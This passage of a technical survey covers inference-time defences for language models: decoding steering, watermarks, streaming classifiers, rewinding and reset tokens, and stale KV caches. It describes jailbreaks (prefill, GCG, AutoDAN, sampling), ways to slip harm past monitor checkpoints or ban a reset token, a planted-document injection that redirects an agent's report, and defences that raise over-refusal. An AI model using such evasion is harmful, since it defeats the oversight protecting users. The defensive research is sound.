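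SafeDecoding also gave little protection to a newer model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven jailbreak methods on Qwen2.5 7B. The undefended model resisted an average of 31.0% of attacks, and SafeDecoding raised this to 32.7%. These results suggest that SafeDecoding's success on Vicuna doesn't transfer reliably. They don't contradict the original paper's figures, because the two papers tested different models and had only two attacks in common, AutoDAN and PAIR.

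SafeDecoding can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that such refusals rose from 17.8% to about 80.3% on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 20.0% to 28.4%, when they used a language model as the judge. When they searched the same answers for refusal phrases, the rise was from 26.8% to 65.6%. SafeDecoding evidently produces many answers that open like a refusal and then help anyway, so the measured refusal rate depends largely on the choice of judge.

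### Successors to SafeDecoding

Wang and colleagues deepened the defence by training a small expert, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), to recover even after a harmful opening. The expert also serves as the draft model for speculative decoding, so the tokens it proposes can speed up generation as well as steer the answer.

After every seven tokens, the engine calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that the small model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. On harmless requests the two models mostly agree, so the ratio is high. The engine then considers only tokens that both models rank highly, but falls back on the large model if this would exclude the large model's highest-ranked tokens. On harmful requests the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies, so the ratio drops. The engine then gives the small model more weight and considers the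 top tokens of either model, because a refusal may rank too low in the large model to be among the tokens they share.

This method cut the success rate of the ten-token prefill attack from 33.0% to 3.6% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.2% to 10.9% on Vicuna. False refusals on Llama 2 7B rose by less than a percentage point, as measured with the model judge. Llama 2 13B took 29% less time per token with the defence than without it, though an operator who already uses speculative decoding would probably gain less.

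The small model's weaknesses showed in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the new method lowered Llama 2 13B's score from 32.3 to 26.5, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 31.5. On Vicuna the new method did better, scoring 22.4 against 15.5 for SafeDecoding and 24.6 for the undefended model. These scores measure word overlap with the reference solution, which is a poor test of correct arithmetic, so the differences are only a rough guide.

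Some contrastive methods avoid the second model by running one model under two prompts. *TERM* (2026) describes two of them, ROSE and Self-CD. ROSE adds a prompt that invites bad behaviour and suppresses the tokens that prompt makes more likely. Self-CD compares the model's outputs with and without an instruction to be safe, and uses the difference to reduce unnecessary refusals. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also uses contrastive decoding to reduce over-refusal. These methods need no training, but the engine must run two passes for each token and store two KV caches.

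Another approach sets a new bias for each token at every step. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the scoring rule of a method called Immune:

S(y) = log p(y) + λ R(y)

R is a reward model's safety rating of the answer so far with token y added, and λ sets how much that rating counts. Unlike a word ban, the rating can depend on the whole context. But an engine that considered ten candidates at each of 200 steps would need 2,000 ratings for one answer. The paper's tests used GPT-4o as the rater. According to *TrajGuard* (2026), ShieldHead avoids a separate rater by adding to the model a small component that scores tokens for risk.

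Zhao and colleagues use probabilities to detect harm instead of changing the next token. At a random 20% of generation steps, their system appends "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the continuation. This probability tends to be higher if the preceding text is harmful. The system then discards the added words. If the average negative log-probability was below 2, meaning a typical probability above about 14% per token, it replaces the answer with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model for these checks to separate harmful from harmless text more clearly, while the original model continues to write the answer.

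The system blocked an average of 95.1% of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 7B and 98.2% on Mistral 7B. It requires the logprobs of words the user chooses, which vLLM and SGLang can supply. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is often not enough, because a chosen word such as "illegal" may not be on it. A baseline in which the model judges the harm in its own response blocked 80.1% on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral. That method can work on text alone, so access to probabilities made a large difference only on Qwen.

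Protecting the first tokens is still useful in speculative decoding. Some engines relax the acceptance test to gain speed, which lets through draft tokens that the main model would not have generated. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that corrects the early tokens towards the main model's output. The method reuses numbers the engine has already calculated, and the paper reports an overhead below 0.001%. It also reports that the method still worked against attacks that delay the harmful content until after the corrected tokens. At best, though, the method restores the main model's level of safety.

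### Why reasoning models are harder to protect

A reasoning model's first tokens belong to its reasoning, so a defence that changes only the first two tokens may not be applied to the opening of the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. In one version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, whether the model refused some prompts depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. An early correction might therefore work on the first model but lose its effect in the second.

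Cutting the reasoning short does more damage. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested LessThink, a defence that does this, on two models that reason about images. Accuracy fell by 15% on one and 17.6% on the other.

A cautious expert model can also make SafeDecoding more likely to refuse harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions trained for safety. The original refused 1.6% of harmless test prompts, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. These differences resulted from training, but an operator who used either safety-trained version as the expert in SafeDecoding would steer the output towards the same refusals.

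### Text watermarks

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a widely copied watermark. Before each token, the engine uses a pseudo-random function of the previous token and a secret key to put a fixed share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. If "I" were the only green token in the earlier example, a bias of 2 would raise its probability from 24% to 71%. The list changes at every step, so the text as a whole doesn't favour particular words.

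A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists from the text alone, without running the model. If G of T tokens are green, it calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(T γ(1 − γ))

which measures how far the count exceeds chance. With half the vocabulary green, 140 green tokens out of 200 give a z of 5.7. Unwatermarked text would reach this by luck less than once in a hundred million tries. The same 70% share in a text of 20 tokens gives only 1.8, which is too weak to prove anything.

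SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, controls how the engine draws each token and leaves the logits unchanged. In a simplified version, the engine draws two candidates from the ordinary distribution and uses the key and the preceding words to give each a pseudo-random score of 0 or 1. It picks the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability. The real method uses more candidates and runs several rounds, as in a tournament.

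The detector checks whether the average score is higher than the 0.5 expected by chance. With probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the two candidates differ about half the time, and the winner has a score of 1 in about 62% of cases. At that rate, the detector would need about 270 tokens to reach a z-score of 4 with the simplified watermark. If the model gave one token a 99% probability at every step, the candidates would almost always be identical, and reaching the same z-score would take more than 160,000 tokens.

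Anthropic now watermarks text from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, and says that customers don't need to change their requests. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the method is a version of SynthID-Text and that Anthropic uses it to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also cites a Google experiment on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers did not differ significantly.

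The watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and most code, where the model has few free choices. Light editing probably leaves some of it, but a complete rewrite removes it. Detecting the watermark shows only that Claude probably contributed to the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy their own writing could cause it to be marked as AI-generated. Anthropic replies that a light proofread may change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation by Claude carries it because Claude chose every word.

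Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike the newest Claude models, it still lets customers change the sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k), and its text may not reliably carry the watermark if they do. Detection also depends on Anthropic, because it holds the key. As of November 2026, it offered the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to businesses that need it to comply with the Act.

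A customer could build a cruder watermark by using a logit bias to favour the same list of tokens throughout. This is easier to discover, since anyone with enough samples could count which words appear too often. With access only to the text, the customer could request several versions of each sentence and keep the one whose words score highest under a private key.

### Choosing among several answers

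Best-of-n selection is the main substitute for people who can't reach the logits. The caller requests n answers, scores them with a classifier or another model, and keeps the best. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, use the same idea for parts of an answer and give the formula for its chance of success. If each attempt has a probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of n is safe is

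1 − (1 − p)^n

If a jailbreak leaves a 10% chance of a safe answer on each attempt, the caller has a 65% chance of finding at least one safe answer in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. If the chance per attempt is 1%, the caller needs about 230 attempts to reach 90%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the classifier makes no mistakes.

Classifier errors matter more when a service retries rejected answers than when it only blocks them. Suppose 10% of attempts are safe, and the classifier passes all of those and 5% of the harmful ones. A service that makes one attempt and blocks it if the classifier rejects it returns a harmful answer 4.5% of the time. If it instead tries up to ten times and returns the first answer that passes, it returns a harmful one about 25% of the time, because each retry is another chance for a harmful answer to pass. For a clearly harmful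 request, a fixed refusal is safer and takes less compute. Retrying makes more sense for legitimate requests, where the classifier may have rejected one badly worded attempt.

Better scoring does not always help much. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested ways of choosing the safest answer by comparing a model with its earlier, pretrained version. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate on one benchmark was 40.5% for the first answer and 40.0% for both a randomly chosen answer and one chosen by comparing activations at layer 12. On the 1.5B version, using layer 12 raised attack success on another benchmark from 25.8% to 34.1%, while the best-performing layer lowered it to 23.0%. These were ordinary chat models, so the results may not hold for reasoning models.

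The price rises in proportion to the number of answers, n, as it does when a caller repeats a question to estimate confidence, and the classifier costs extra. The caller can request the answers in parallel, but has to wait for the slowest and can't show the user any text before choosing one.

Sampling several answers also increases the chance that one of them complies with a request the model would usually refuse, especially at high temperatures. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a refusal and 10% to a compliant opening, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the compliant opening to 25%. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy sampling and drew ten answers to each at a temperature of 2. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was coherent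 and did not refuse.

The proposed remedy is to check the greedy answer first. The engine generates it one token at a time and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, which usually happens within a few tokens, the engine discards it and samples at the high temperature. Otherwise, it returns the greedy refusal. This raised the share of refusals that persisted at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% on average. The check added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts the models did not refuse, because the engine reuses the prompt's KV cache.

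The check needs only text, so a customer whose API still accepts a temperature setting can approximate it by sending a short greedy request before the real one. The check can't make a model safer than its greedy answers, so a jailbreak that already makes those answers unsafe will get past it.

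## Which safeguards need to stop or rewind a generation?

When an answer turns harmful despite the safeguards on its first tokens, software can stop it, discard it and request another, or return to a point before the harm began and continue from there. Suppose a model is writing a ten-page report on pesticides, and one sentence on page nine explains how to poison someone. Stopping leaves the reader with an unfinished report. Starting again means regenerating nine pages, and the new version may contain a similar sentence. Returning to the end of the previous sentence discards only the harmful sentence.

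Stopping, retrying and rewinding a generation require different kinds of access. Anyone who receives the text as the model generates it can stop reading and close the connection, and anyone who can send a request can retry. Rewinding to an earlier token requires either truncating the engine's token sequence and KV cache or sending the text to keep as a response prefill.

### How Anthropic stops an answer midway

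Anthropic's API has used streaming classifiers to stop answers since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. When a classifier detects a possible policy violation, the API ends the stream and returns "refusal" as the stop reason. In Anthropic's example, the customer has already received the text "Hello.." by then. Refusals continue until the customer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered the refusal, or clears the conversation.

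The API returns the refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. The response usually names a policy area, such as cyber harm or biological harm. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells customers to discard any partial text, although they still pay for it. A classifier can also refuse before the model has written anything. Anthropic charges for these early refusals in only three categories, where it measures few false positives, and says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards.

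Customers can have another model take over after a refusal. They can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities, so a less capable model may answer a request that Claude Fable 5.1 declines. Falling back helps people doing legitimate security or biology work, which Anthropic acknowledges can trigger the classifiers. For about an hour after the switch, the API usually sends new turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model.

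Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts over. When the customer is streaming, the fallback model receives the partial text and continues from where the first model stopped, so the passage that triggered the classifier can remain in the answer. A customer who must not display such passages needs to turn streaming off or hold the text back.

### How much text a classifier needs

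Anthropic's developer guides give no error rates for these classifiers, but researchers have tested open ones in detail. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that reads the conversation alongside the main model. It rates each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid stopping an answer over one odd rating, it raises a flag only after two such ratings in a row.

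To train it, the team had to find where each harmful answer first became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were harmful, the token was a candidate. But models can continue an innocent opening in a harmful way, so another model judged the text up to that token without any continuation. The first token flagged by both checks marked the start of the harm.

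On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a version that reads the whole answer first. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. Both averages use the better-scoring of two strictness settings on each benchmark, so an operator who must choose one setting in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

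The team also tested how quickly the classifier reacts. Human annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Reasoning was harder because it is informal and loosely structured. The classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that included the model's reasoning.

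A classifier built for complete answers can monitor a stream by rereading the text at regular intervals, but this takes a lot of compute. Without caching, checking a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens means processing 16,896 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer after counting a set number of harmful tokens. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after reading the first 18%. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. Training on unfinished text mainly reduced false alarms, since a classifier of the same size trained only on complete answers caught 98.4% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged 36.8% of harmless ones.

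Operators can choose between fewer false flags and fewer missed harmful answers by changing how many harmful tokens trigger a flag. When Li and colleagues raised that number from one to ten, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

These results come from the group's own dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers, and real traffic would probably be harder for the monitor. The monitor also sees the prompt, and in this dataset, flagging every answer to a harmful prompt without reading the answers would be right 78.5% of the time. Some of the early stops may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the opening of the answer.

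Harmful answers also make up 44% of the dataset, far more than on an ordinary service. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the same error rates would produce 97 correct stops and 226 false alarms per 10,000 answers. About 70% of the stops would interrupt harmless answers, so a fallback or retry is important.

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several streaming monitors and counts an answer as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point. If a monitor had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm at each token, it would stop 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers.

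*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows when a monitor checks the text could delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint or start with a harmless preamble. Checking throughout the answer prevents the delay tactic but creates more chances for a false alarm.

### Delaying text or withdrawing it

If a classifier needs 40 tokens to recognise harm, the service can either hold those tokens back until the classifier has checked them, or show them immediately and withdraw them if the classifier flags them.

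The delay depends on how much text the service holds back. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer if the service checked all of it before showing anything. If the service held back only the latest 40 tokens, the first word would appear 0.8 seconds late and the rest would follow at normal speed. But this buffer hides all the harmful text only if the classifier flags it within 40 tokens. If the classifier took 128 tokens, the user would already have seen 88 harmful tokens.

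Withdrawing text after it appears avoids the delay of checking it first, but the user may already have read or copied it. Through an API, the provider has to rely on the customer's program to discard text it has already received. Withdrawal may be acceptable for an insult, which does most of its harm if it stays on the screen, but it is a poor choice for a working password or dangerous instructions. An application that executes commands as the model writes them should also wait for the check, because deleting a command from the screen does not undo its effects.

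### Searching for a safer continuation

One early method, *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, 2023), made rewinding part of generation. It works with a frozen model, so it needs no further training. The engine treats possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a short sequence of tokens. It follows a branch, has the model rate the result, and can go back to try another.

This kind of search takes a lot of computation. For example, if an engine tried four ten-token continuations at every step and kept one, it would generate 800 tokens for a 200-token answer, and rating the continuations would take more computation. An operator or the owner of a local model can add the search without changing the weights, but they need control of the generation loop.

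### Training a model to reset

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to start again without an outside search. When an answer turns harmful, the model generates a special reset token and writes a new answer. The serving software removes everything up to and including the reset token before returning the answer. The rejected text stays in the model's context, which Zhang and colleagues thought could help it write a safer replacement.

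Each training example was a harmful answer cut off at a point where a classifier, Llama Guard 2, already judged it unsafe, followed by the reset token and a safe answer. After this training alone, Llama 3 8B reset only 0.2% of its answers in the safety tests. In a second stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, some of which penalised unnecessary resets. It then reset 49.9% of its answers.

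With resets, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, down from 5.2% with the same two stages of training but no resets. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The paper's abstract gives 6.1% as Llama's starting rate, but its results table lists that figure as Gemma's final rate. The classifier Llama Guard 2 helped select the training examples and graded these tests, so the models may have partly learned its standards.

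The method also helped against attacks:

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling a compliant opening | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| A version of GCG that also suppresses the reset token | 73.0% | 21.0% |

SafeDecoding offered no protection against a ten-token prefill, whereas a model trained to reset can do so at any point. Resets also helped against repeated sampling. When Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt, resets cut the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer from 66% to 16%.

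Many of the resets were unnecessary. On the safety tests, users waited about one second longer for the first useful token, and throughput fell by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues largely removed this slowdown, while keeping a similar level of safety, by subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 20 made the model about twice as likely to give a harmful answer. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

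Whoever serves the model has to recognise the reset token and remove the rejected text, so the caller needs no access to the KV cache. A provider could therefore use the method behind an ordinary API, though it would have to hold back streamed text or withdraw it after a reset. On a local runtime, the user can turn the safeguard off by banning the reset token with a logit bias. Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers could not do this.

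### Going back only part of the way

A full reset also discards the harmless part of an answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that this is wasteful when pages of output contain one toxic phrase, as in the pesticide example. Its method, BSAFE, trains the model to return to any point in the answer and write a safe replacement. An operator can adjust how readily the model does this for each safety policy.

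*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) finds BSAFE still inefficient because the model has to rewrite the problematic segment. In the newer method, the model generates one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back. As with a full reset, the serving software has to handle these tokens.

Other systems leave the decision to a separate classifier. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, combined such a classifier with a rewind of the KV cache. In their main experiment, it worked as follows:

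1. The engine holds back the latest 40 tokens and shows the user everything before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the classifier checks the whole answer so far.
3. If the classifier flags the answer, the engine deletes the 40 hidden tokens and shortens the KV cache by the same amount.
4. The model writes 40 new tokens and the classifier checks again, for up to five attempts.

Without any intervention, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 12.3% of the test prompts. Hu and colleagues tried several ways of continuing after a rewind. They measured quality as the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged Qwen's answer better than its own. The wait is the average number of tokens for which the user sees nothing, including the first 40.

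| After rewinding | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 tokens |
| Prefill the start of an apology | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 tokens |
| Ask the model to criticise its answer | 5.8% | 54.7% | 58 tokens |
| Ask for criticism that starts with the apology | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 tokens |

Sampling again helped only a little, even with five attempts. The request and the text leading up to the harmful passage were still in the context. Changing what the model did after the rewind produced larger improvements.

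Rewinding also made contrastive decoding more practical. When Hu and colleagues applied strong contrastive decoding to every token, 6.6% of the answers were harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero. When they used it only after a rewind, 4.6% were harmful and the quality score was 49.6%.

Rewinding further worked better than retrying more often. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped helping when about 4.5% of the answers were still harmful. With a larger buffer and a single attempt, the rate fell to about 1%. Short rewinds may often return to a point where the answer has already taken a harmful direction, which would explain the difference. A larger buffer lengthens the wait, and quality also declined gradually as interventions increased.

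The Qwen Team later tested CARE with Qwen3Guard-Stream as the classifier. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from Qwen3 4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. With reasoning turned on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and from 59.0% to 88.9%, respectively. The average wait was 70 tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

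### Checkpoints on a local model

Vauban's Guard tool saves and rewinds a local model's KV cache. Vauban's documentation gives no figures for how often Guard catches harmful text or produces a safer continuation, so the CARE experiments are better evidence that the approach can work.

On an ordinary transformer, a cache checkpoint can be just a position in the text, because the engine can delete all cache entries after that position. For Llama 3.1 8B, going back 40 tokens removes 5 MiB from the cache.

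The engine also restores the rest of the generation checkpoint, except the random state. Resampling helped little in CARE, so the engine should preferably change the prompt or the probabilities too.

### What a rewind saves

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, the answer turns harmful after its 260th token, and a classifier detects this at token 300. The model runs on the laptop from the earlier examples, which processes 500 prompt tokens per second and generates about 20 tokens per second. The table compares ways to get back to a 300-token answer, assuming the second attempt is harmless.

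| Method | Prompt and prefilled tokens to process | Tokens to generate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind the KV cache by 40 tokens | 0 | 40 | 2 seconds |
| Prefill the first 260 tokens, with the prompt cached | 260 | 40 | 2.5 seconds |
| Prefill the first 260 tokens, with nothing cached | 2,260 | 40 | 6.5 seconds |
| Start again, with the prompt cached | 0 | 300 | 15 seconds |
| Start again, with nothing cached | 2,000 | 300 | 19 seconds |

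Most of the time saved comes from not regenerating the first 260 tokens. Caching the prompt saves only four seconds here, but it saves more when the prompt is long.

Prefill is almost as fast as a true rewind. On a server with prefix caching, the difference can be smaller still, because the cache may hold the first part of the answer as well as the prompt. With blocks of 16 tokens, 141 full blocks cover 2,256 of the 2,260 tokens, so the server reprocesses only the last four. An operator may therefore get most of the benefit of a rewind without writing code to edit the cache.

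With a hosted model, restarting a generation costs more than rewinding it would. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and $0.25 per million for cache reads. In the example above, generating the 300 tokens again costs 3.5 cents without a cached prompt and about 1.6 cents with one. Regenerating only 40 tokens would cost 0.2 cents at the same output price, but Anthropic's API doesn't offer that option. Fable 5.1 also reasons before it answers, and restarting can repeat that reasoning. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add 5 cents, more than the rest of the example.

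Although rewinding uses the least compute, it is, like retrying, better suited to legitimate requests, where the problem is one passage in a long answer. If the request itself is harmful, returning to token 260 leaves the model with the same request and an answer already heading towards harm.

### What a caller can do with text alone

A customer of a hosted API can run a streaming classifier on their own computer and close the connection when it flags the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream works for this because it needs only the text. Classifiers that read the main model's activations can't monitor a closed model, since the customer has no access to them. The customer can also discard the answer and resend the request, optionally with an added instruction or to another model. Anthropic recommends switching models after a refusal, because the same one will usually refuse again.

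The customer can return to token 260 only by sending the first 260 tokens as a response prefill, which the newest OpenAI and Claude models don't allow. The nearest substitute is to quote the text in a new message and ask the model to continue it. The model may repeat, rephrase or comment on the text, so the customer has to check where the two parts meet. For a long report, it may be easier to request each section separately and regenerate only the one that fails.

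Losing prefill also rules out forcing the model to begin with an apology. Developers can still ask the model to criticise its flagged answer, which in CARE worked about as well as the apology alone. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to reset could block most prefill attacks without removing prefill, but they tested this only on two small models.

Anthropic still allows a narrow form of prefill after some refusals. Its *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own prompt cache, so a customer who retries on another model would normally pay to write the prompt to a cache again. A refusal can come with a token that refunds this extra cost. In some cases, the customer can also append the first model's partial answer to the request and have the second model continue it.

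The token expires after five minutes. The rest of the prompt must stay the same, and the customer sends back the partial answer as it arrived, apart from small changes such as removing spaces at the end. The second model can then continue from token 300, but this method provides no way to return to token 260.

If the first model has already used tools on Anthropic's servers, the customer can claim the refund only by continuing the partial answer, so that the tools don't run and cost money a second time. Developers whose applications run their own tools need a similar rule, because restarting an answer could repeat an action, such as placing an order.

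## What goes wrong when cached state is kept, shared or restored?

An application that rewinds a conversation has to return the text and the KV cache to the same point. If it shortens only the text, the model continues from a cache that still contains the deleted part. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that this mistake is easy to make with ordinary software and can make a model send confidential data to an attacker. Other faults arise when customers share a cache, or when someone restores a generation and expects the same answer again.

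### A deleted branch that the model still reads

Suppose a company uses an agent, a model that can act through software tools, to send a confidential report to its finance department. While looking up the recipient, the agent reads a document, planted by an attacker, that gives a different address. The application rejects this branch of the work, deletes it from the transcript and tells the agent to send the report. To save time, it keeps the session's KV cache and gives the model only the last instruction.

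For example, the conversation might have 1,000 tokens before the lookup, 300 in the rejected branch and 50 in the final instruction. The transcript now has 1,050 tokens, but the model attends to 1,350. The attacker only needs to place text where the agent might read it, and doesn't need to access the cache or cause the deletion.

To isolate the effect of the cache, Zhang and Yang ran the final step twice, once with the cache still holding the rejected branch and once with the cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript. They fed the model identical tokens both times, checked that the attacker's address was not among them, and used greedy sampling to rule out chance, so only the cache could explain a different recipient.

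The test covered seven open-weight model families. The planted text arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message, and ranged from a neutral statement to a command. This gave nine cases per model.

| Model | Wrong recipient, old cache | Wrong recipient, rebuilt cache |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
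| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Total | 25 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The neutral statements alone redirected the report in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for the commands. The old cache was also longer than the rebuilt one, which could have affected the result. Zhang and Yang therefore overwrote the attacker's address in the rejected branch with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 failures disappeared.

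They also ran each case with the rejected text still in the prompt, and the outcome matched the old-cache run all 63 times. This is expected, because the cache holds the same keys and values that the model would compute from the text, so keeping the cache has the same effect as never deleting the branch. The three models that made no mistakes were still attending to the rejected text and might act on it under a different prompt.

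The fault also affected payments, emails, file deletions and credential uploads. Across these and the original message task, the old cache changed the action in 128 of 180 cases on the four susceptible models. Random sampling made little difference. At temperature 0.7, Phi-3.5-mini chose the attacker's address in 178 of 180 samples.

The test application did not check the recipient before sending. Checking it against a list of approved addresses would have blocked all 25 messages, as would a schema that permits only those addresses. Neither would help if the deleted text changed the wording of a report or the choice between two approved recipients. The results come from a single preprint and need independent replication.

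### How ordinary software leaves the cache behind

In Transformers, a developer can carry the cache from one turn to the next by passing `past_key_values` back to the model. Removing a message from the application's own list does not change the cache. When Zhang and Yang used this documented method without any special code, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed again in all nine cases.

The fault also persisted after a rollback in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph saves the conversation at each step and lets developers return to an earlier step. Zhang and Yang used this feature to remove the rejected branch and confirmed that it was gone from LangGraph's saved state. With a retained KV cache, the agent still chose the attacker's address in 25 of 45 cases across five models.

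LangGraph had restored all the messages but not the cache, which it doesn't manage. Both LangGraph and the cache worked as designed, but combining them caused the fault. A developer who inspected the transcript would have found nothing wrong.

Adding an instruction to ignore rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14 of 45, but GLM-4-9B still failed every time. The cache doesn't mark which passage the application rejected, so the model cannot reliably follow the instruction.

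### Three repairs and their costs

Zhang and Yang tested three ways to return the cache to the right point:

1. Rebuild it by running prefill over the remaining transcript.
2. Truncate it to its length before the rejected branch.
3. Restore a copy saved before the branch began.

Each fix eliminated the fault in all 36 cases on the four susceptible models. Truncation needs neither a new prefill nor a saved copy, so it is usually the best choice for an ordinary transformer. In the example above, the developer would call `crop(1000)` before sending the final instruction. A saved copy of those 1,000 tokens would take 125 MiB for Llama 3.1 8B.

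To estimate the cost of rebuilding, Zhang and Yang timed prefill on one engine for prompts of up to 960 tokens. The time in milliseconds for n tokens was about

t(n) = 16.17 + 0.0127n

which gives 29 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. They extended this line to longer prompts to compare rebuilding one session's cache with clearing the whole server. The times are totals across all affected sessions.

| Situation | Rebuild one session | Clear the whole server |
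|---|---|---|
| Server with 64 tenants | 101 ms | 6,481 ms |
| 32 long-running agent sessions | 2,301 ms | 73,620 ms |
| One session with a 128K-token context | 1,620 ms | 1,620 ms |

These estimates are probably too low, because prefill time grows faster than linearly for long prompts. Zhang and Yang did not compare the speed of the three repairs.

### Which software is exposed

The fault can occur only if the application keeps a session handle, which is a reference to a cache that it extends with new tokens each turn. Automatic prefix caching in vLLM and SGLang avoids this by matching the tokens in each new request against the cache. In the example, the new request would match the first 1,000 tokens and then diverge, so it would not use the rejected branch's blocks even if they were still in memory.

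llama.cpp's server also compares each request with its cache. Zhang and Yang consider it exposed only if an application saves a slot and restores it after the deletion. They did not test this, and the risk seems small if the server compares the restored slot with the next request too.

They recorded commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown. OpenAI's prefix caching should be safe when the customer sends the full history each time, but customers cannot inspect the cache to confirm this.

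Someone who holds the cache can check for the fault by comparing the cache's length with the transcript's. In the example, the cache would hold 1,350 tokens and the transcript only 1,050. This check doesn't work for recurrent models, whose state stays the same size however much text they process.

### Removing text from the middle of a cache

Truncation is enough when the rejected text is at the end, but it is a poor solution when 30,000 tokens of useful work follow a bad document, because it discards that work too. Deleting only the document's cache entries doesn't remove its influence on later entries.

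In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After the model had processed the prompt, Li changed the status to "shipped" and replaced only that field's cache entries. When models answered without reasoning first, they still acted on the old status.

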